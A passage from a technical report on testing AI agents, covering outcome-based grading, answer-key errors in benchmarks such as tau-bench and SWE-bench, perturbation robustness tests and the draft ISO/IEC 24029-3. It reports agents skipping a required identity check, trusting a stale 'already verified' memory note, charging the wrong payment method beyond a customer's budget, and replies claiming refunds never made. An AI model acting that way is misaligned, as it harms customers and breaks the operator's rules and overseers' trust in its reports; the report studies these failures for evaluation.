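Checking the final outcome works for the booking because the tester can list the acceptable end states, the records contain everything that matters, nothing harmful or irreversible happens along the way, and the task has an end.

A task often has more acceptable end states than the tester expects. Suppose the airline has two flights on 13 June at the same fare, and the customer doesn't mind which one she takes. A test that accepts only one flight number fails every run that books the other flight. Cao and colleagues found that some tasks in τ-bench similarly leave out legitimate ways to finish.

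The tester can instead state a condition, such as "a seat on any flight on 13 June". *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) does this for 555 customer-management tasks, such as payments, travel and support. Its state checks look at selected fields, and can require a particular value, any value, or a list of a minimum length. These checks can miss unwanted changes that τ-bench would detect by comparing the whole database, such as an agent also cancelling another customer's ticket. They detect this only if their author thought to protect that ticket, and only 45 of the 555 tasks have a check that protects other records.

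Records may also omit something important. Run C produces the right booking, but the booking doesn't show that the agent skipped the identity check. Flynt describes a similar problem with question answering. Suppose someone asks whether Morgan, an employee, could have known by 5 March that a client might leave, and the agent answers yes because it has read a report dated 12 March. The answer may be true, but the agent based it on evidence Morgan couldn't have had by then.

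Test data can also be too limited to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) audited tests in which a model turns a question into a database query. Some wrong queries returned the same results as the corrected ones because the data lacked cases where they would differ. If the airline's test database has only one flight on 13 June, an agent that ignores a request for a morning flight will still book the right flight and pass.

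The third condition fails when an agent does damage before the run ends. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists unsafe actions that an automated analysis found in runs of τ-bench's airline tasks. One agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, paid with the wrong credit card and couldn't reverse the purchase. Another charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. A check of the final state would give both runs a score of 0, the same as a run in which the agent did nothing. If the second agent had refunded the $2,010 an hour later, the final balance might have been correct, even if the customer's rent payment had bounced in the meantime.

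A task that never ends has no final state to check. For example, an agent might watch a traveller's bookings all summer and rebook whenever an airline cancels a flight. The tester could check the bookings every midnight, but an agent that lost a seat in the morning and recovered it by evening would pass. A rule that applied to the whole period would catch the lost seat. Even for short tasks, the result depends on when the tester checks. Run D fails if the call drops after step 5 and passes if it lasts one step longer.

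Tutoring fails several of these conditions. If a model teaches a student to add fractions, the result that matters is the student's understanding, which no database records. A quiz at the end of the lesson helps, but the student may have already known the answers or guessed them, or may forget them within a month. A trial comparing students who had the tutor with students who didn't would measure the tutor's average effect, but it wouldn't show whether any single conversation succeeded. A robustness test would also need another group of students for each perturbation.

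Judging advice by its outcome is also unreliable because good advice can turn out badly. If the agent tells a customer with firm plans to buy the cheaper fixed ticket, and she then falls ill, the outcome is bad but the advice was sound. Flynt excludes style, persuasion, creativity and subjective quality from his checker, so a tester who cares about those still needs a person or a model to judge them.

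### Errors in the answer keys

Even when all four conditions hold, someone has to write the target, and audits of well-known benchmarks have found many mistakes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* cites Cuadron and colleagues' finding that 24 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks contain errors. Princeton's results page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* also lists tasks with dates in the past, which make the requested action impossible. The benchmark's maintainers released corrected task sets in March 2026.

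Software tests have similar faults. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. The 138 problems make up 27.6% of the benchmark, so if all the others were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty. These faults often occur because it is hard to list every correct end state. Most bugs have several correct fixes, and a test written around one can reject another.

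Correcting the answer keys is slow, and auditors don't agree on what needs correcting. *SALUS* (2026) reviewed a random 200 of the 1,534 development tasks in BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, and found errors in 68 (34%). After their own manual review, BIRD's maintainers had changed 21 of those 68 tasks in November 2025 but left the other 47 as they were. *Pervasive Annotation Errors* corrected 48 of 100 random tasks from the same set, changing the reference query in 41. Error rates of 34% and 48% would seldom arise by chance in samples of this size if both teams applied the same standards, so their standards probably differed.

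The same happened with τ-bench. The success rates in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) imply that it excluded 19 of the 50 airline tasks, 16 for wrong answer keys and 3 for faulty customer instructions, compared with 24 in the audit by Cuadron and colleagues.

Answer keys can be much more accurate than this. *MetroLLM-Bench* (2026) tests language models as ticket machines for six transit systems. An independent reviewer checked a sample of 50 cases and confirmed all 38 expected routes, 36 of 38 fares and 49 of 50 outcomes. In one confirmed error, a passenger keeps changing their mind, and the key gave the total for two adults instead of one. Explicit fare rules probably explain much of the difference, because a program can calculate a fare from them, whereas the author of a τ-bench task has to interpret a written policy and a customer's wishes.

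A developer can catch some task errors automatically. Banerjee and colleagues run a reference solution for each task from a fresh environment and check that it reaches the target. This would catch a task that requires a flight in the past. It can't catch an ambiguous instruction, or a wrong target if the reference solution makes the same mistake.

### Grading replies and grading states

CRM-Agent-Bench measures how much a tester misses by grading only what the agent tells the customer. Each task has a contract, which is a list of checks on the agent's reply, its actions, their arguments and order, the final state, and anything the agent must not do. A run counts as a strict success only if it passes every check. The sixteen systems tested had strict success rates between 64.3% and 83.6%. For four of them, Banerjee and colleagues also calculated the success rate from the reply check alone,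 which was 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points higher than the strict rate.

The comparison is evidence against grading replies, because an agent can report a refund that it never made. It isn't evidence against grading final states, since the stricter score includes the state checks. On the 180 tasks with a target state, the sixteen systems' pass rates on the state check ranged from 73.9% to 96.7%, but these rates can't be compared directly with strict success on all 555 tasks.

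In one of their runs, the agent processed the same $15.50 checkout twice, and only the state check caught the error. The agent's reply, its actions and their order all passed, but the customer's loyalty balance was 310 instead of 155.

Part of the gap may come from tasks in which nobody graded the reply, rather than from replies that misled a grader. Of the 555 tasks, 153 have no requirement for the reply, so every system passes them at the reply stage. Gemini 3.8 Flash met the requirement in 371 of the other 402 tasks. Adding the 153 gives it a success rate of 94.4% at the reply stage, compared with a strict rate of 83.6%.

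We also can't tell how much of the gap the state checks could have found by themselves. The action checks accounted for 45 to 50 of the roughly 60 tasks removed per system. But Banerjee and colleagues applied them before the state checks, so a mistake that both kinds of check would have caught counts as an action failure. Only 200 of the 555 tasks have any state checks, including tasks whose checks only protect existing records.

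### Faulty keys in a robustness test

In a robustness test, the tester uses the same key for ordinary and perturbed runs. If the key is wrong, some of the error should cancel. Let $w$ be the share of tasks with faulty keys. On the sound tasks, the agent's success rate is $s$ before the perturbation and $s'$ after it. On the faulty tasks, it passes at rates $q$ and $q'$. The fall that the tester measures is

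$$(1-w)(s-s') + w(q-q').$$

If the agent passes the faulty tasks equally often in both conditions, the second term is zero. The measured fall then has the right sign but is too small. With half of the keys faulty, a true fall of 20 points is measured as 10. A ratio of the two success rates avoids this error if the agent never passes a faulty task, because the factor $1-w$ appears in both rates and cancels.

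*How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* has data that show this, although it compares two methods and not two conditions. With GPT-4o, a standard method, ReAct, succeeded in 39.6% of runs on all 50 airline tasks, and IRMA, which reformulates the agent's input, succeeded in 45.2%. On the 34 tasks without wrong keys, the rates were 49.4% and 57.1%. The figures imply that the methods passed 15 and 16 of 80 runs on the 16 tasks with wrong keys. Including those tasks reduced IRMA's lead from 7.6 points to 5.6, but the ratio of their success rates barely changed, from 1.15 to 1.14.

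The Princeton researchers compared results on all 50 airline tasks with results on the 26 sound ones. Without the faulty tasks, accuracy rose for every agent, and safety and predictability scores rose for almost all of them. Predictability improved most, which makes sense because an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

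The way consistency is calculated partly explains this. A task's outcome score depends only on how much the runs agree, so an answer key that reversed every verdict would give the same score. The other parts of the consistency score, which compare actions and costs between runs, don't use an answer key.

The robustness result is consistent with cancellation but doesn't prove it. Most models already scored close to the maximum for faults and format changes, so there was little room to improve. The smaller set of tasks also makes every score noisier.

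Cancellation fails when the key contains the same mistake that the perturbation makes the agent more likely to make. Suppose a tester has 100 booking tasks. The agent books the right date in 90 of them with the original wording and in 70 with a vaguer one. Whenever it is wrong, it books one day too late. The table shows what the tester would measure, on average, with different faults in the keys.

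| Faulty keys | Passes, original wording | Passes, reworded | Fall | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 70 | 20 | 0.78 |
| 20 keys that the agent never matches | 72 | 56 | 16 | 0.78 |
| 20 keys that are also one day too late | 74 | 62 | 12 | 0.84 |
| 48 keys that are also one day too late | 51.6 | 50.8 | 0.8 | 0.98 |

The second row shows the cancellation. In the third, the agent's mistakes on the faulty tasks count as successes, and it makes more of them after the rewording. The last row has the same share of faulty tasks as the original airline set, and an agent that has lost 20 points looks almost perfectly robust. In these last two rows, the measured fall is $1-2w$ times the true fall, so it would disappear if half of the keys were faulty. This is a worst case, since an impossible date or an ambiguous instruction doesn't usually cause one particular mistake to be scored as correct.

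A faulty answer key can also make a robust agent look fragile. Suppose 10 of the 100 tasks have two equally good flights, the key accepts only one, and the agent always picks whichever is listed first. When the accepted flight is listed first, the agent passes 90 tasks, including 9 of these 10. If a format change reverses the list, the agent books the other flight and those 9 tasks fail. The measured pass rate falls by 9 points, although no customer is worse off.

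Rereading the tasks whose verdict changed would expose this problem quickly, because only those tasks contribute to the measured drop. If the same 100 tasks are run twice, that might mean reading 10 or 20 answer keys instead of 100. But this won't find every error. If the agent is right before the rewording and wrong after it, a faulty key can cause both runs to be marked wrong, which hides a real loss. The tester should therefore also reread a sample of the tasks that failed twice.

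### Adding other checks to the outcome

A short list of prohibited actions is the easiest addition to an outcome check. For the airline, adding the identity rule to the target of one seat and one fee is enough to fail both run C and run E. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents unrelated to the work of the same name by Cuadron and colleagues, similarly checks both the record of the agent's actions and the files it leaves behind.

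CRM-Agent-Bench shows roughly how much such a list adds. It has 165 tasks that prohibit certain actions, certain arguments or changes to protected records. An attempt to call a prohibited tool counts as a violation even if the tool rejects the call. Across the sixteen systems, 91.2% of the 2,640 runs on these tasks broke no prohibition, but only 66.8% passed the whole contract. The prohibitions therefore changed the verdict in at most 8.8% of runs, and most failures came from work the agent didn't complete properly.

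The model that broke the fewest prohibitions, Nemotron Super 3 120B, ranked 14th of the sixteen in strict success. It made the fewest tool calls per task, and an agent that does less has fewer chances to do something forbidden. A list of prohibitions also covers only the actions its author thought to forbid.

Flynt's GroundEval goes further and uses a contract for the evidence behind an answer, which states the records the agent must look at, the records it may not see, and the date after which nothing counts. The agent gets separate scores for its answer and its search. When the question is whether something never happened, such as a report that nobody wrote, the search counts for 70% of the total. The program then multiplies the total by $(1-v)^2$, where $v$ is the rate at which the agent's tool calls broke the limits on access or date. An agent with a 50% violation rate keeps a quarter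 of its score.

A program applies such a contract the same way every time, which makes it useful for comparing versions of an agent. But Flynt's three worked examples don't show that it catches failures an answer key would miss, because the agent's final answer was wrong in all of them. The two language-model judges that scored one of these answers 0.85 and 0.9 saw only the question and the reply. An ordinary answer key would have failed that answer without any record of the search. The contract gave the run a combined score of 0.191 because the agent received some credit for how it had searched.

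The contracts may also have faults. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 96 questions about a simulated company, with and without access to the company's records. It scored lower with access on two of the three kinds of question. On cause and effect, it scored 0.06 with access and 0.22 without, and on whether something had happened, it scored 0.36 with access and 0.49 without. Incomplete searches may have misled the agent, or the contracts may reject reasonable answers. Flynt doesn't report an independent audit that would distinguish these explanations.

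Language models can judge things that are hard to write into a contract, such as whether the agent explained the fee clearly. But according to *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026), they tend to favour whichever answer comes first, longer answers regardless of quality, and answers from their own family of models. Earlier work that KC cites found that an answer's position could change how often it won by up to 25 percentage points. KC had one small open model compare good answers with deliberately damaged copies. When the two answers swapped places, its verdict stayed the same for 63% of the English pairs and 48% of the Swahili ones. These figures are rough because the test used only ten good answers per language. KC also describes nine ways to damage a record of tool calls, such as changing an argument or deleting a step, but gives no results for them.

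A judge's bias cancels out in a robustness test only if the perturbation doesn't affect whatever causes the bias. If the perturbation makes customers write vaguely, the agent may write longer replies, and a judge biased towards long answers will then score the perturbed runs too highly. Banerjee and colleagues reduce this problem by limiting their judge's role. It sees only the customer's instructions and the agent's messages, and must quote a passage to support each decision. A program checks that the quotation is real, and the judge can't overrule the checks on actions and records. This division of work seems sensible, though a real quotation can still support a wrong judgement.

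### How much of the oracle problem remains

Checking the final outcome solves the oracle problem for a run that ends in a recorded state, as long as the target is right and the run did no harm along the way. The main weakness is the target, since audits found errors in about a third to a half of the tasks in two well-known benchmarks. Much of the difficulty has therefore moved from judging runs to specifying the correct outcome.

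Checking the final outcome is still an improvement, because correcting a specification can fix many verdicts at once, while correcting a misjudged transcript fixes only one. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu and colleagues used 50 tasks for 6,000 perturbed runs, so each task's grader scored 120 runs. A mistake in one grader can make 120 verdicts wrong, but a tester who has saved the final states can correct the grader and rescore all 120 without running the agent again.

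Checking the final outcome doesn't make every decision about correctness easier. Whether run D should pass depends on how much the airline minds a booking that is briefly on the wrong date. A program can apply the airline's decision to thousands of runs, but the airline has to make it, and two airlines might reasonably decide differently.

Outcome checks hardly help with advice, tutoring and other conversations that leave no record of what matters, so testers need experts or model judges. One call can also include both kinds of work. If the customer changes her flight and then asks whether travel insurance is worth buying, the airline's records are enough to judge the change but not the advice.

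## What to vary, how many runs to make, and what the ISO drafts ask for

A tester who has a sound target for each task still has to choose which runs to make. Customers can phrase a request in thousands of ways, and any tool reply can arrive late or in a new format, so no test can cover every case. The tester's choice of what to vary and how many times to repeat each run largely determines what the test can show.

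### Where and when to change a run

A tester can introduce a perturbation in at least five places. The table gives an example of each for the booking change.

| Place | When the agent meets it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Opening request | Before step 1 | "Could I fly a day later?" |
| Later user message | Between turns | The customer consents to the fee and asks about baggage in the same sentence |
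| Tool reply | After a tool call | The booking tool changes the seat, but its reply never arrives |
| Interface | Whenever the agent reads a tool's description | The field "date" becomes "new_travel_date" |
| Stored memory | At the start, or when the agent looks something up | A note from last month's call lists the customer as "already verified" |

The right response to a tool failure can depend on when it happens, even if the error message is the same. If the booking tool times out before it changes the seat, the agent should call it again. If it times out afterwards, the agent should look up the booking first, because a second call might charge the customer another $50.

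It is better to tie a perturbation to an event than to a step number. The first call that changes the booking is step 5 in the reference run and step 4 in run C, so a fault injected at step 5 would affect different actions in the two runs. The tester should also report how many runs reached the event. An agent that never asks for consent never receives an ambiguous reply to that question, so its lack of failures on that test would not be evidence of robustness.

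The memory example shows why the choice of perturbation depends on the definition of robustness. The airline requires an identity check in every call, so the old note does not change what counts as success. But an agent that trusts the note will skip the check and produce run C, which passes a test of the final booking.

### How AgentPerturb keeps a task solvable

*AgentPerturb*, whose twelve families each combine a target (what the agent reads) with a type of change (missing, redundant or incorrect information), has the most explicit procedure for keeping the task the same. A language model writes each change, working from examples. A separate model then checks the result, and Xu and colleagues discard and regenerate any candidate that fails one of four checks:

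- Only the chosen target has changed.
- The goal and the expected answer or final state are the same.
- At least one path still leads to the expected result.
- The task still runs.

The third check matters most when the change removes information. In the corporate acquisition described earlier, the deleted valuation multiple, 17.1, still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could open, and a simulated user would have supplied it on request. The agent neither looked it up there nor asked for it. Instead, it multiplied the purchase multiple of 4.5 by the target's earnings of $466 million and reported $2,097 million, which is the price of the acquisition, not the value it added.

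The checks are only as reliable as the model that applies them, and one of the paper's examples should fail them. Xu and colleagues illustrate incorrect information in a user's request by changing the branch of a code repository that the agent should work on from "main" to "release". An agent that works on "release" has done what the user asked. Most incorrect changes are probably milder, because the instructions to the generating model restrict them to recoverable slips in spelling, naming or configuration. The results for this type therefore mostly concern small errors rather than false facts.

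APEX-Agents tasks have no earlier conversation, so a model generated one and then perturbed it. If the ordinary runs lacked the generated conversation, the measured drop also includes the effect of adding it.

*AgentPerturb* makes all its changes before the agent starts. Its tool changes alter tool descriptions but not live replies. For faults during a run, Xu and colleagues point to other benchmarks, including ReliabilityBench, which uses timeouts, partial responses and stale data, and ToolMaze, which tests whether agents change their plans after a tool fails.

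### Results for ten models

Xu and colleagues ran each model once on each ordinary task and once on each of that task's twelve perturbed versions. The loss in the table is the drop in score divided by the score on the ordinary tasks.

| Model | APEX-Agents, ordinary | Perturbed | Loss | Toolathlon, ordinary | Perturbed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 | 29.7 | 12.6% |
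| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 | 28.3 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 | 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 | 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 | 23.0 | 28.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 | 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 | 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 | 8.3 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 | 7.1 | 40.8% |
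| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 | 7.1 | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 | 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 | 18.7 | 22.1% |

A model's ordinary score poorly predicts its loss. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest ordinary score on APEX-Agents but lost almost half of it. Models ranked as more capable by a general index tended to lose less, but the link was weak and not statistically significant with ten models. The models' ranking on one benchmark also hardly predicted their ranking on the other. Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should measure robustness in the setting where they will use the agent, and the table supports this conclusion.

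Individual scores are much less certain than they look. Toolathlon grades each run as pass or fail, so Qwen3.8-Max's ordinary score of 12.0 is three tasks out of 25, and Hunyuan-3-High's 16.0 is four. With four passes in 25 runs, the 95% interval for the true pass rate is about 5% to 36%. GPT-5.6 Sol's 34.0 is odd because no number of passes in 25 or fewer runs gives that percentage. Toolathlon has 79 tasks, but the study includes only the 25 that finished all their runs within the computing budget, so it may be missing the longest tasks, where errors have the most time to affect the result.

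### Does the target matter more than the type?

Xu and colleagues report that which tasks suffer depends more on where a change occurs than on what kind of change it is. For each pair of the twelve families, they measured whether the two families hurt the same tasks, after adjusting for the model and for ordinary performance. A correlation of 1 would mean that the tasks rank in the same order of damage under both families.

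Pairs of families with the same target had an average correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.37 for pairs with the same type, a difference of 0.08 (95% interval 0.00 to 0.15). Pairs that shared neither averaged 0.39, so sharing a type made no visible difference and sharing a target made a small one. Two of the three strongest correlations were between families that shared neither, such as missing context and incorrect user requests (0.66). The analysis covers three models on 25 tasks, or 75 model-task combinations.

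This only weakly supports a general rule. A developer who has tested missing information in the user's request can't assume that redundant information in the same place will hurt the same tasks. The average harm in each family is more useful in practice. On Toolathlon, missing information in the user's request did far more harm than any other combination, while on APEX-Agents several combinations did similar harm.

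Hunyuan-3-High's successful runs used 73% more tokens on average under perturbation. The median hardly changed, but a few runs fell into long loops of repeated attempts. A tester who budgets from the median run will therefore set aside too little money, and one who stops long runs early will count some slow recoveries as failures.

### Fixed messages or a simulated customer

A test that continues past the opening request needs a way to produce the customer's later messages. The easiest way is to replay them from the reference run. Every repetition then gets the same messages, so any difference between runs comes from the agent and its tools.

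Replay is sound for whole runs only while the agent's messages still fit the recorded answers. In the reference run, the customer's second message agrees to the $50 fee. After the vaguer request, a careful agent might first ask, "Do you mean 13 June?", and the replayed answer would be, "Yes, the fee is fine." The agent might take this as a yes to both questions, or it might ask again and get the customer's recorded goodbye. Either way, the test penalizes the agent for asking a sensible question. Replay remains sound for testing a single step from a frozen history.

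A simulated customer, usually another language model with a hidden instruction, can answer the agent's questions. *AgentPerturb* needs one for its missing-information tasks, where the correct action is to ask. But simulated customers also make mistakes. In Cao and colleagues' study, one once approved a booking and ended the conversation in the same message.

The simulated customer's mistakes limit what a test can prove. Suppose they cause one run in 200 to fail, and the agent itself never fails. The chance of 299 runs without a failure is then only 22% (0.995 to the 299th power). If they cause one run in 25 to fail, the chance is practically zero. To show that an agent fails in under 1% of runs, the tester must either use a simulated customer that causes failures much less often than that, or read every failed run and exclude those the customer caused. In the second case, the tester should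 also exclude passing runs that the customer spoiled, or the agent will look more reliable than it is.

A compromise is a scripted customer with one fixed answer for each kind of question, such as the date, the booking code or the consent. A language model only has to recognise which question the agent asked. This removes most of the variation in wording and keeps the conversation coherent, but it can't handle unforeseen questions. A dozen answers would probably be enough for the booking change, but they wouldn't be enough for a conversation about travel insurance.

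### How many runs are enough

Suppose an agent fails each run with probability $\theta$, independently of the other runs. The chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-\theta)^n$. At 95% confidence, the tester can rule out every $\theta$ for which that chance is below 5%, so the highest failure rate left is

$$\theta_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

Five clean runs show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 45%, because an agent that fails 45% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing five runs in a row. At the same confidence, showing a failure rate under 10% takes 29 clean runs, and showing one under 1% takes 299. For $n$ clean runs, the upper bound is approximately $3/n$ once $n$ is above 30 or so.

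These are minimum numbers, because they assume that no run fails. If one run fails, the tester needs 46 runs in total to show a failure rate under 10%, and 473 to show one under 1%. An agent may also easily not pass the test even if its true failure rate is below 10%. One that fails 5% of the time has only a 23% chance of completing 29 clean runs. To have a 90% chance, its true failure rate must be about 0.4%, far below the 10% limit being tested.

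A typical robustness test has many *cells*, or combinations of task and perturbation. With 50 tasks and five perturbations there are 250, and bounding each cell's failure rate at 1% takes 250 × 299 = 74,750 clean runs. At the 2024 τ-bench price of $0.61 per run, which covers both the agent and the simulated customer, that is about $45,600 for one version of one agent. A bound of 10% takes 7,250 runs and about $4,400. Some of these bounds could still be wrong. If every cell had a true failure rate of exactly 10%, about 12 of the 250 would produce 29 clean runs by luck.

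Measuring a fall in success also takes many runs. If all runs are independent, a tester needs about 680 in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85%. With 130 ordinary and 130 perturbed runs, as in the Princeton airline test, the fall has to be about 13 points for the same chance of detection. Using the same tasks in both conditions makes smaller falls detectable, but a tolerance of 5 points is still hard to check with tests of the usual size.

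### What pooling buys and hides

Few developers will make 74,750 runs, so most pool cells and bound the average failure rate. The table shows what they lose by pooling for 50 tasks and five perturbations, assuming every cell has the same number of runs and no failures.

| What gets its own bound | Number of bounds | Runs for under 10% | Runs for under 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each task under each perturbation | 250 | 7,250 | 74,750 |
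| Each task, averaged over perturbations | 50 | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| Each perturbation, averaged over tasks | 5 | 250 | 1,500 |
| The whole test | 1 | 250 | 500 |

The averages are valid even if some cells are much harder than others. For a given average failure rate, a record with no failures is less likely when failure rates differ between cells than when they are equal, so the bound is conservative.

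But the average failure rate can be low while one cell's is high. With 1,500 runs, each cell gets six. One task could fail 39% of the time under one perturbation and still have a 5% chance of six clean runs, and it would raise the average over 50 tasks by less than one percentage point. If that cell is the vague wording for customers who hold two bookings, the airline will learn of the failures from those customers. Pooling suits decisions about the agent as a whole, such as whether a new version is worse than the old one. A rule that protects individual customers needs more runs on the cells where a failure would do the most harm.

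Repeating the same 50 tasks doesn't show the airline how the agent handles other kinds of request. If the 50 tasks are a random sample of what customers ask and the agent fails none of them, the share of requests that it always fails could still be up to 5.8%. Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) likewise separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and calculates the two differently (Jamison, 2026, *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*).

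NIST also recommends mixed models, a statistical method that uses all the data to estimate the difficulty of each task and the effect of each factor. In a robustness test, the estimate for a task with few runs would also use data from the other tasks. The simplest version assumes that a perturbation has a similar effect on every task. *AgentPerturb* suggests caution about this assumption, since even changes to the same target hurt sets of tasks that overlap only partly.

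### Tasks gained and tasks lost

Totals can hide tasks gained and tasks lost. For example, two agents could each pass 80 of 100 tasks with the original wording and 72 after a rewording, yet differ in how many tasks they gained and lost. Paired counts help a tester judge whether such changes are more than chance.

| | Pass both | Lost after rewording | Gained after rewording | Fail both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
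| Agent 1 | 72 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| Agent 2 | 60 | 20 | 12 | 8 |

The two agents' totals are identical. Agent 1 lost eight tasks and gained none, while agent 2 lost 20 and gained 12. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split as uneven as agent 1's would occur in fewer than 1% of tests, and one at least as uneven as agent 2's would occur in about 22%. The evidence that rewording hurts agent 2 on average is therefore weak, although 32 of its verdicts changed.

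To judge those 32 changes, the tester again needs a second set of ordinary runs as a baseline for how many verdicts change without a rewording. If 30 change, the rewording had almost no effect, but if only four change, agent 2 is sensitive to rewording even though this isn't visible in its total.

*AgentPerturb* reports enough to reconstruct one set of paired counts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed seven of the 25 ordinary Toolathlon tasks, and those seven tasks have 84 perturbed versions. Xu and colleagues found 20 runs in which the model failed a perturbed version of a task it had passed, so it passed about 64. Those passes alone would give it a score of 21.3% across all 300 perturbed runs, and the reported score is 21.4%. Unless many runs went ungraded, the model therefore passed almost none of the 216 perturbed runs on the 18 tasks it had failed. Ordinary variation between runs would normally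 turn some failures into passes as well as some passes into failures, so the perturbations probably caused most of the 20 failures.

The same check doesn't work for APEX-Agents. A fall from 88.0 to 47.0 over 300 runs equals 123 lost successes, but Xu and colleagues count only ten runs that went from success to failure. APEX-Agents gives partial credit, which might account for the rest of the loss, but then the other 290 runs would have lost about 39 points each on average. The audit may have missed most of the failures.

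In 27 of the 30 failed runs, the model never mentioned that anything might be wrong, and in 13 it accepted a corrupted value and used it in its answer. But the sample contains only failures by one model, so we can't tell from it how often an agent notices a bad input and recovers.

### What the draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 requires

The statistical part of the ISO/IEC series (ISO, 2025) comes closest to an official method for such tests. It requires developers to set a threshold before the assessment, justify it, and count the system as robust if the measured result is better than the threshold. Developers can set the threshold for the drop in performance between normal and abnormal conditions, the share of failed tests, or an estimated probability of failure.

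Fixing thresholds in advance is a good rule because it stops a developer from choosing a limit that the agent has just met. ISO leaves the numbers to the developer. For the airline, the developer might allow success to fall by at most 5 points and the agent to skip the identity check in at most 1% of calls.

For the share of failed tests, the draft compares the "measured" failure rate, meaning the observed one, with the threshold and sets no minimum number of runs. This is a weakness because an agent with no failures in five runs passes any threshold, although its true failure rate could be 45%. The final text could fix this in one sentence by requiring that the upper confidence limit be compared with the threshold instead.

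Another clause requires developers to test each part of the domain against its own threshold and to justify how they divide the domain. This limits how far they can pool results. If "customers with two bookings" is a separate part, a good average over all customers isn't enough. Developers could get around this by defining very broad parts, which is presumably why the draft requires a justification.

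ISO also requires tests of each perturbation separately where possible, and of "meaningful combinations". Combinations can do more harm than the separate results suggest. An agent may handle a vague request by searching for flights again, and handle a failed search by trying once more, but reach its step limit when both happen. Five perturbations have ten pairs, so bounding each pair at 1% on 50 tasks would add 149,500 runs to the 74,750 for the separate tests. The number of extra runs therefore depends heavily on which combinations count as "meaningful". *AgentPerturb* tests no combinations, and its twelve families would make 66 pairs.

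The draft also recommends *minimal pairs*, a normal and an abnormal input that differ only in the feature under test. This works for the opening request, but the two runs have different histories from the agent's first reply on, so only the perturbation can be kept minimal.

### Sequences and the size of the output space

For systems that act over time, ISO describes reachability as a variation of stability or sensitivity "where the AI agent is used in a loop". Statistical tests can miss sequences that lead to forbidden states, and ISO notes that the probability of these missed sequences is hard to assess. It therefore recommends such tests only when the output space has few enough dimensions and the tests include enough sequences to cover it.

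Taken literally, this excludes language-model agents. Even if a tester recorded only which of six kinds of action the agent took at each step, a six-step run would have 46,656 possible sequences, and differences in the wording of the messages would add vastly more.

But covering every sequence is a different aim from estimating how often the agent fails. If 299 runs produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is under 1%. The number of possible sequences doesn't matter, because the failure rate is the combined probability of all the failing ones. The bound applies only to customers like those in the test, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who looks for the rare bad sequence. That is a better reason for caution than the size of the output space. The recommendation would be more useful if it distinguished the two aims.

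### How the four definitions fit the draft

| Definition | Closest clause in the draft | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Each step | Targeted tests, scored by the share that fail | A way to combine steps into a run |
| Divergence between runs | Stability and sensitivity | A distance between runs whose inputs differ after the first step |
| Final outcome | Fall in performance | A measure of success for tasks with tools |
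| Rules on the whole run | Reachability | Rules about order, and a method for large output spaces |

The draft's method fits the final outcome best, because a developer can measure success with and without the perturbation and compare the drop with a threshold. ISO leaves the choice of performance measure to separate documents on classification, regression, clustering, recommendation and language processing. Judging by their titles, none of them covers an agent that has to leave a database in the right state.

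Single-step tests also fit, because a frozen history is an ordinary input. Divergence matches the wording of the stability clause but not the clause's method, which assumes independent inputs.

Reachability concerns states and not the order of events, but a tester can still use it to check rules on the whole run by adding markers to the state. For example, a marker can record whether the agent has verified the customer. Run C then reaches the forbidden state "booking changed, customer not verified", which the reference run never enters. Any safety rule on a finite run can be checked this way, as long as the markers record enough of the past. The draft doesn't mention this technique, and adding a sentence on it would cover the order rules that the airline cares about.

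The draft also allows a developer to achieve robustness by organisational means, for example by detecting an unusual input and handing control to an operator. An agent that passes an ambiguous call to a human colleague could therefore count as robust. The developer should then test how reliably the agent recognises such calls, and how often it hands over calls it could have handled.

### Status of the draft and other official work

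The draft text dates from 8 December 2025 and carries a warning that it may change without notice. BSI published the British edition, *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3 Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), for public comment on 2 February. According to the Serbian standards body's page *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3* (ISS), the draft reached stage 40.60, the close of voting, on 28 April. In June 2026, ISO still listed the 16-page document as a draft under development, so developers can't yet claim conformity with a finished standard.

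In June 2026, no title on the project list of ISO's AI committee, SC 42, mentioned agents, conversations or trajectories. The closest were early-stage projects on the reliability and the resilience of AI systems, and a series on testing. A standard on AI system logging had reached the final-draft stage. It could help indirectly, because applying any rule about a whole run requires a record of it.

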